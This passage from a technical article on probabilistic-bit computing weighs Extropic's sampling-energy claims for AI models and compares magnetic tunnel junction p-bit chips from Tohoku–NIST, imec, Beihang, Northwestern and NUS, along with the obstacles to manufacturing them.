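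Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples, so each extra decimal digit multiplies the sampling energy by 100. An ordinary digital number needs only three or four more bits for that. The next table applies this to Extropic's model, for p-bits with inputs near zero, where *σ* is 1. It leaves out the readout and assumes that the FPGA's energy stays the same:

| Samples | Typical error | Sampling time per layer | Energy per token | Gain over H100 at 10% utilization |
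|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.64 microseconds | 0.29 microjoules | 139× |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 microseconds | 0.31 microjoules | 131× |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 milliseconds | 3.0 microjoules | 14× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 20 milliseconds | 273 microjoules | 0.15× |

The model has 25 sampling layers in sequence, so 10,000 samples per layer would take 5 milliseconds per token without parallel copies. Running copies of a layer in parallel would shorten that time but use the same energy. Extropic estimates 59 microseconds per token with 32 samples, compared with a measured 102 microseconds for an H100 that generates one token at a time. The company acknowledges that a GPU is far more efficient when it serves many users at once.

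Neural networks often tolerate low precision, so a language model may never need an error as low as 0.001. It is still unclear whether it can tolerate an error of 0.18 in layer after layer. Extropic's text-quality results don't resolve this, because they come from models that did not round their internal values to fit the p-bit encoding. The published energy and quality figures are therefore for somewhat different models.

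### Designing models around the hardware

Averaging may be unnecessary if a model is trained to work with random bits from the start. Li and colleagues trained a series of p-bit layers to turn random noise into a recognizable 128×128-pixel color image, using a single sample. The image was blurry, and the group presents it as a proof of concept. This approach is still the most promising answer to the sampling problem, because using one sample instead of 32 would cut the sampling energy by a factor of 32.

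The best reason for optimism about p-bits in AI is that researchers have spent far less effort on models for them than on models for GPUs. Today's models suit GPUs because they evolved on them, and Extropic designed the Z1 before it considered transformers. The company thinks a chip that also took over the FPGA's work could be up to 1,000 times more efficient than a GPU, but that is also a projection.

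Companies' heavy investment in GPUs and in models that run on them is a serious obstacle to p-bits. Normal Computing, a competitor, objects in *AI inference needs new hardware* that p-bits require users to train new models. Extropic's own work supports the point, since it had to replace attention and remove most of the links between neurons. Perkowitz expects the quickest gains from hybrids that add specialized chips to conventional systems. Some of these chips speed up matrix multiplication itself, so they address the main use of energy more directly than p-bits do. IBM, for example, has run language models on 288 linked copies of its brain-inspired NorthPole chip.

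P-bit machines also hold few weights compared with today's AI models. In Extropic's encoding, each weight uses four links, so a Z1 with 2.1 million links can hold at most about 530,000 weights. A sparse model with as many weights as GPT-2-small, 85 million without the readout, would need at least 160 chips. Extropic plans a billion-p-bit cluster for 2027, which would need about 3,700 chips and hold at most two billion weights. The company says the largest current models have several trillion. The chips could load new weights while running, but would then lose much of the benefit of keeping the weights in place.

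Extropic announced a $14.1 million seed round, according to TechPowerUp. On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to demonstrate Z1 clusters on generative-AI benchmarks and to make a successor chip, the Z1.5, at a US factory. The money depends on a final agreement and on project milestones. The letter was one of seven worth $874 million in total, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

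Camsari also has a commercial interest in the field, as co-founder of Flucta, a startup developing probabilistic hardware for running AI models. But Camsari asks the narrower question of whether such hardware can beat conventional machines in cost and speed "on the tasks it suits".

### Optimization without new AI models

The clearest examples of such tasks are hard optimization problems, such as route planning, scheduling and satisfiability. Using p-bits for these doesn't require retraining an AI model, because the user writes the problem directly as weights and biases. On large spin glasses, FPGA p-bits have already used less energy than a GPU, with the reservations given earlier. Any saving would reduce the power companies use for optimization, but not the power used by chatbots.

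The benefit also varies between optimization problems. The usual translation of the traveling salesman problem uses 10,000 p-bits for a tour of 100 stops, which would easily fit on a Z1. But each p-bit needs links to almost 400 others to enforce the rules and represent the distances between stops. Each p-bit on the Z1 has 16 links, so the network would need many copies of each p-bit, which slow the search. Problems whose parts each interact with only a few others, such as Max-Cut on a sparse network, suit the Z1 much better.

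## How close are magnetic p-bits to a manufacturable chip?

The DAC-free p-bit uses freely fluctuating magnetic junctions (sMTJs), which are still far from mass production. By November 2026, researchers had run p-bit tasks on factory-made chips with tens of thousands of magnetic junctions, but those junctions are stable and need a voltage pulse for every random bit. Tohoku University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published results from one complete sMTJ p-bit on a silicon chip, and it was slow.

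### What one chip would need

The junctions have to sit in the wiring layers above the transistors, as they do in magnetic memory, and fluctuate quickly. The smallest change from a memory cell would be a perpendicular junction with a lower energy barrier. But *Superparamagnetic and Stochastic-Write Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for High-Speed True Random Number Generation* (Sun, Safranski and colleagues, 2025), a review from IBM and New York University, argues that such a junction can't get much faster than a fraction of a microsecond. Its speed depends on the size of the free layer, which manufacturers can't shrink much below 30 nanometers across and 1 nanometer thick. With a relaxation time of 0.2 microseconds and five relaxation times between updates, a p-bit would update a million times per second, compared with 100 million for the projected 7-nanometer digital p-bit.

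In-plane junctions are much faster. Single devices have produced about half a billion random bits per second that passed standard randomness tests. In an ideal in-plane junction, the magnetization can point in any direction in the plane with equal ease, so there is no barrier to cross. The relaxation time then varies only with the square root of the ratio of volume to temperature. Warming such a junction by 10 degrees would change its relaxation time by less than 2%, compared with 15% for a junction with a barrier of 5 *kT*.

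Real in-plane junctions do have preferred directions, and these differ from device to device, even on the same die. Sun and colleagues mainly suspect mechanical stress left over from manufacturing, which acts on the magnet through magnetostriction, the coupling between a material's shape and its magnetization. They estimate the resulting barrier as

barrier = 1.5 × magnetostriction coefficient × stress × volume of the free layer

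For a junction 35 nanometers across and 2 nanometers thick, a stress of 0.1 gigapascals gives a barrier of 1.4 *kT*, which would be harmless in a memory cell with a barrier of 40 *kT* or more. But the stress in these layers can reach about 1 gigapascal, which would give a barrier of 14 *kT* and, by the formula for thermal flipping, a relaxation time of about a millisecond. This is a worst case, since the unwanted barriers seen so far are several *kT*. The DAC-free design corrects for differences in speed by adjusting its delays, but a practical delay circuit could hardly cover a range from nanoseconds to milliseconds.

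The review calls for cutting the magnetostriction to about a tenth, the stress to about a fifth, or both, while keeping the large difference between the junction's two resistances. This is a materials research problem that a better circuit can't solve.

Magnetic fields are another difficulty. With the magnetization the review assumes, a field of 1 millitesla, roughly twenty times the Earth's, would shift a junction of this size from 50/50 to about 64/36. The field can come from inside the device, because the fixed layer is a magnet a few nanometers from the free layer.

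Finally, the chip must store the weights and add them up. An array of 32,768 p-bits could form a 32×32×32 grid with 95,232 links between nearest neighbors. If every p-bit were linked to every other, there would be about 537 million weights, and the junctions would be a minor part of the chip.

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Acceleration of Stochastic Neural Networks Enabled by Bit‐Cell Level Co‐Design*, propose storing the weights in stable junctions beside the unstable ones. Their cell for a 4-bit weight has 26 transistors and eight junctions, four of each kind, so a 64×64 array would need 16,384 unstable junctions. Making thousands of these is still hard. Citing their "currently low fabrication yield", the group, from MIT and Western Digital, emulated the array on an FPGA and took all the random bits from one real junction. The prototype recognized handwritten digits with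 96.5% accuracy, the same as with random numbers from software, which suggests that the junction is random enough for this task.

### The Tohoku–NIST chip

According to Tohoku University, the US chipmaker SkyWater Technology made the transistors and lower wiring for Yoon and colleagues' chip in a 130-nanometer process, which is old by current standards. The university then added the sMTJs and upper electrodes in its own facilities.

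The group left off the last metal layer to keep the surface smooth for the junctions, but this exposed tungsten contacts that can oxidize. The wafers therefore immediately got a protective coating, which the group gently removed just before depositing the magnetic layers.

The die measures 5.2 by 3.6 millimeters and holds test structures at different stages of completion: 150 bare sMTJs, 240 sMTJs that each have one transistor, and 150 complete p-bit circuits. This let the group check each stage separately:

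| Stage | What the group varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sMTJ | current, from −80 to +50 microamperes | moved from mostly low to mostly high resistance |
| sMTJ with one transistor | gate voltage, from 0.7 to 1.0 volts | output fluctuated by about 0.1 volts near a gate voltage of 0.85 volts |
| Complete p-bit | control voltage, from 0.5 to 0.8 volts | average output followed an S-shaped curve from 1.8 down to 0.45 volts |

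The complete circuit amplifies the small fluctuation using an extra transistor that steadies the current, a stage with an adjustable threshold, and an inverter. The S-shaped response is the main result because it means the cell works as a p-bit with the magnet and transistors on the same piece of silicon. Earlier machines mostly used separate sMTJs wired to a circuit board.

The output fell only to 0.45 volts, when it should have reached 0. The group attributes the shortfall to the physical properties of the transistors, because it did not appear in circuit simulations. A digital circuit might still read 0.45 volts as a 0, but with less margin for noise.

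Speed is a bigger limitation. Most of the sMTJs stayed in each state for milliseconds, so a p-bit built on one could make at most a few hundred independent updates per second. The junction in the working cell measured 25 by 100 nanometers, the most elongated shape on the die, and elongation raises the energy barrier to switching. Rounder junctions on the same die might be faster, but the published measurements don't include a fast one.

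The cell also needed an applied magnetic field, because the stray field from the fixed layer made most of the sMTJs fluctuate only at negative current, and the p-bit circuit can supply only positive current. The group expects to correct this by redesigning the fixed layer, which seems realistic because Iftakher and colleagues ran their memristor machine without an applied field.

The Tohoku–NIST cell takes an analog voltage as input, so a machine with digital weights would still need DACs. It is a different design from the DAC-free p-bit, although Fukami, Kanai and Ohno are authors of both papers. The integration work matters for both designs, but a stray field this strong could be even worse for the DAC-free p-bit, because if the junction almost never leaves one state, no choice of delay can produce the full range of probabilities.

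In 2025, a Chinese team had already described running p-bit tasks on a factory-made magnetic memory chip, so Tohoku University's claim of a world first holds only under a narrow definition. The Chinese chip, though, used stable junctions, which need pulses to switch.

### A 32-kilobit array of pulsed junctions

*Chip‐Level Voltage Controlled Magnetic p‐Bits Array with Variation Compensation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a chip with 32,768 junctions in a grid of 256 by 128. The Belgian research center imec made the chip with 40-nanometer transistors.

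These junctions hold their state until a voltage pulse arrives. The pulse lowers the energy barrier between the junction's two states, and the magnetization starts to swing around. When the pulse ends, the barrier returns and the magnetization settles in one of the two states. The chip counts a change of state as 1 and no change as 0, so unlike the 250-junction machine, it doesn't have to reset the junction between bits.

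The pulse length sets the probability that the bit is 1. At 1.9 volts, pulses of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64 nanoseconds give probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. A pulse 10 picoseconds too long raises a 50% probability to about 57%. A digital setting controls the pulse length by selecting resistors in an on-chip pulse generator. Like the DAC-free p-bit, the chip converts a number into a length of time, but it does so for a single controlled pulse instead of a continuous random signal.

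The group tested the junctions with a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has links only between its two layers. One layer had 784 units for the pixels of a handwritten digit, and the other had 256 hidden units. A junction with a probability range of 0.2% to 97.5% reached 94.01% accuracy, compared with 94.78% using random numbers from software. Another junction, with a range of 9.5% to 89.9%, reached only about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

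The low end of the probability range matters most because most pixels belong to the empty background and should almost always be 0. If no probability can go below 1%, about eight of the 784 pixels light up by chance in a blank image. In simulations, that minimum alone reduced accuracy to 93% of its normal value, while capping probabilities at 80% reduced it by less than 2%.

Bao and colleagues handle mismatched junctions with a method they call tail truncation:

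| Probability the network asks for | What it gets |
|---|---|
| below 10% | always 0, from software |
| 10–20% | a junction set to 20% |
| 20–80% | a junction set to the requested value |
| 80–90% | a junction set to 80% |
| above 90% | always 1, from software |

With this method, 28 other junctions from the chip each reached more than 94%, and so did all 28 working together. This is good evidence that a network can tolerate mismatched devices, but the test covered fewer than one in a thousand of the junctions on the chip.

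Tail truncation also changes the distribution that the network samples from, and it can keep a search stuck in a trap. In the earlier trap with three p-bits, an update at *T* = 1 has a 4.7% chance of escaping. Tail truncation would reduce that chance to zero, and the network could not escape at any effective temperature below about 1.4. The method still helped in the group's own traveling salesman test, because unwanted flips late in the search were the bigger problem.

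The chip only generates the random bits. A host computer calculates the weighted sums, stores and updates the weights, and supplies the fixed 0s and 1s for extreme probabilities. A separate microcontroller selects each junction, sets its pulse and reads the result.

At the system level, this chip uses about 94 picojoules per random bit, while the junction itself uses less than 0.03. The group claims a nearly tenfold energy saving, but that compares the junction alone with a digital circuit that uses 0.234 picojoules per bit. The present system uses about 400 times as much energy as that circuit. Better integration might remove much of the overhead, but the saving is a projection until someone builds such a machine. Yoon and colleagues did not publish an energy figure for the Tohoku–NIST cell.

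### Other voltage-controlled machines

*Ultra-Fast Ising Machine for Combinatorial Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chip with three times as many junctions. The 96-kilobit array was made on a pilot line for magnetic memory, also with 40-nanometer transistors. The Chinese team, based at Beihang University, used it to plan wiring routes on computer chips, with an FPGA calculating the sums. In one example, more than 95% of runs found the shortest wiring after 10,000 iterations.

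On a standard task with 100 units and 10,000 rounds of updates, the group reports 25,000 solutions per second per watt, millions of times better than a GPU. At the chip's 40 milliwatts, that is one nanosecond per update, which is about the length of a single pulse and leaves no time for the FPGA to calculate the next one. The GPU in the comparison takes 3.2 microseconds per update, while the GPU that Camsari's group tested took 20 picoseconds on a large grid. That grid had far fewer links per unit, but the gap is still a reason to doubt the reported advantage over the GPU.

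Pedram Khalili's team at Northwestern University took an approach closer to the DAC-free one. Northwestern Engineering's *a scalable probabilistic computer* (2025) describes a custom digital chip combined with voltage-controlled junctions. The junctions produce bits that are roughly equally likely to be 0 or 1, and digital circuits convert them to the required probability. According to the Beihang group, the machine has 1,143 units and combines 16 successive bits into one random number, which takes 160 nanoseconds. Like the DAC-free p-bit, this existing machine sets its odds digitally, but it uses many bits per update instead of delays.

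### The Singapore processors

The National University of Singapore (NUS) has built a series of machines from separate junctions. The first, in 2024, had 80 sMTJs. *Energy-efficient superparamagnetic Ising machine and its application to traveling salesman problems* reports that this machine solved a 70-city traveling salesman problem. Two more machines followed in 2026, with 144 and 250 junctions.

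The 144-junction processor works on quadratic assignment problems, such as placing departments in a building so that those that exchange the most material are close together. Spintronics-Info's figure for the update rate works out to 100,000 per second for each junction. Besides being 3.2 times faster than a CPU, the processor used 58.3% less energy, according to NUS CDE (2026), the university's College of Design and Engineering. It therefore drew about a third more power than the CPU, but for less than a third of the time. It also found valid, high-quality answers across the whole test set, while D-Wave's quantum annealers struggled with the larger problems.

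The hardware saving is real but modest, and a CPU is easier to beat than a GPU or an FPGA. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 250-junction machine still makes fewer updates per second than either of those, which they attribute mainly to the small number of junctions and the unoptimized circuits.

Their machine offers another way to deal with mismatched devices. Like the FPGA annealer by Onizawa and colleagues, it runs linked copies of a problem. Each of its 16 copies uses one junction, and the links allow a copy on a poor junction to follow its neighbors. On problems with 100 nodes, linking the copies was up to 20 times more efficient than running them independently.

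The group projects that a chip with a million junctions would make about 10¹⁵ updates per second at 10⁻¹³ joules each, for a total of 100 watts. Each junction would update about once per nanosecond. That speed looks optimistic, because the measurement behind the projection used 4-nanosecond switching pulses and the present design also has to reset and read each junction.

### How the machines compare

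| Machine | Size | Published speed | What sets the odds | Task shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC-free p-bit | number of junctions not announced | not announced | digital delays | 512-unit spin glass |
| Tohoku–NIST chip | 150 complete p-bit circuits, results from one | milliseconds between flips | analog voltage | S-shaped response only |
| Chip by Bao and colleagues | 32,768 junctions | pulses of about 0.6 nanoseconds | pulse length, optionally voltage | recognizing and generating digits |
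| Beihang chip | 96 kilobits | pulses of 0.3–1 nanosecond | pulse length | routing wires on chips |
| Northwestern machine | 1,143 units | 160 nanoseconds per update | digital circuits fed with random bits | factoring |
| NUS, 144 junctions | 144 junctions | 14.4 million updates per second | tunable junctions | quadratic assignment |
| NUS, 250 junctions | 250 junctions | 3.125 million updates per second | analog voltage from DACs | factoring, Max-Cut |

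The pulse lengths are for single junctions and the NUS rates are for whole machines, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. Even if a chip's pulses are fast, long delays from its host computer can still slow the whole machine.

### What magnetic memory production carries over

Chipmakers already sell logic chips with built-in magnetic memory, so they know how to deposit the layers, pattern junctions a few tens of nanometers across and connect them to transistors. They can also make the two resistance states easy to tell apart. On the chip by Bao and colleagues, the two states averaged 93 and 259 kilohms, with standard deviations of 6 and 14 kilohms, so reading errors should be extremely rare.

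A p-bit's probability is harder to control than its resistances. A memory cell works as long as every write succeeds and the bit then holds its value. Makers can ensure this with a strong write pulse and a high energy barrier, so small differences between cells hardly matter. In a p-bit, those differences change the probability or the speed.

Designs that apply pulses to stable junctions are the closest to existing production. Sun and colleagues write that current-driven versions can use the same junctions as magnetic memory, on the same chip, with changes only to the circuits that write and read them. *Tunable Random Telegraph Noise in Stable Perpendicular Magnetic Tunnel Junctions* (2025) reports that repeated pulses can make memory junctions flicker much like sMTJs, and that high-barrier junctions are less sensitive to temperature and device shape. With very short pulses, 10 degrees of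 warming might shift 50/50 odds by only one or two percentage points.

But pulses cause wear. The Beihang group tested its voltage-controlled junctions up to 10¹³ cycles, which is very high for a memory, but a p-bit that received a pulse every nanosecond would reach that count in less than three hours. A p-bit chip therefore needs far more endurance than a memory chip. The junctions might last much longer than 10¹³ cycles, since the group had not found their limit.

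Current-driven junctions are also hard to combine with the most advanced transistors, which supply less current as they shrink. A free-running sMTJ avoids this problem because the circuit only has to read it. Sun and colleagues therefore consider sMTJs the better match for advanced chips, once manufacturers can make them uniform. Researchers also don't yet know how the fastest sMTJs behave on a real chip. They measured these devices with laboratory equipment that draws enough current to disturb the magnet, so a proper test needs measuring circuits on the chip itself.

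### What TSMC has disclosed

This manufacturing gap makes TSMC's unspecified part in the DAC-free work interesting. Tohoku University describes the design as "compatible with modern semiconductor manufacturing", but its announcement doesn't mention a product, a manufacturing process or a date. Such plans may still exist, since chipmakers often keep early development work confidential.

Harry Chuang, one of Sun's co-authors, is probably the H. Chuang who co-wrote a 2021 conference paper on magnetic memory in a 16-nanometer process, which Sun and colleagues cite. The collaboration may therefore have had direct access to expertise in magnetic memory. But a memory process is tuned for junctions that never flip by themselves, and a factory would need a version tuned for junctions that flip all the time to make the DAC-free p-bit.
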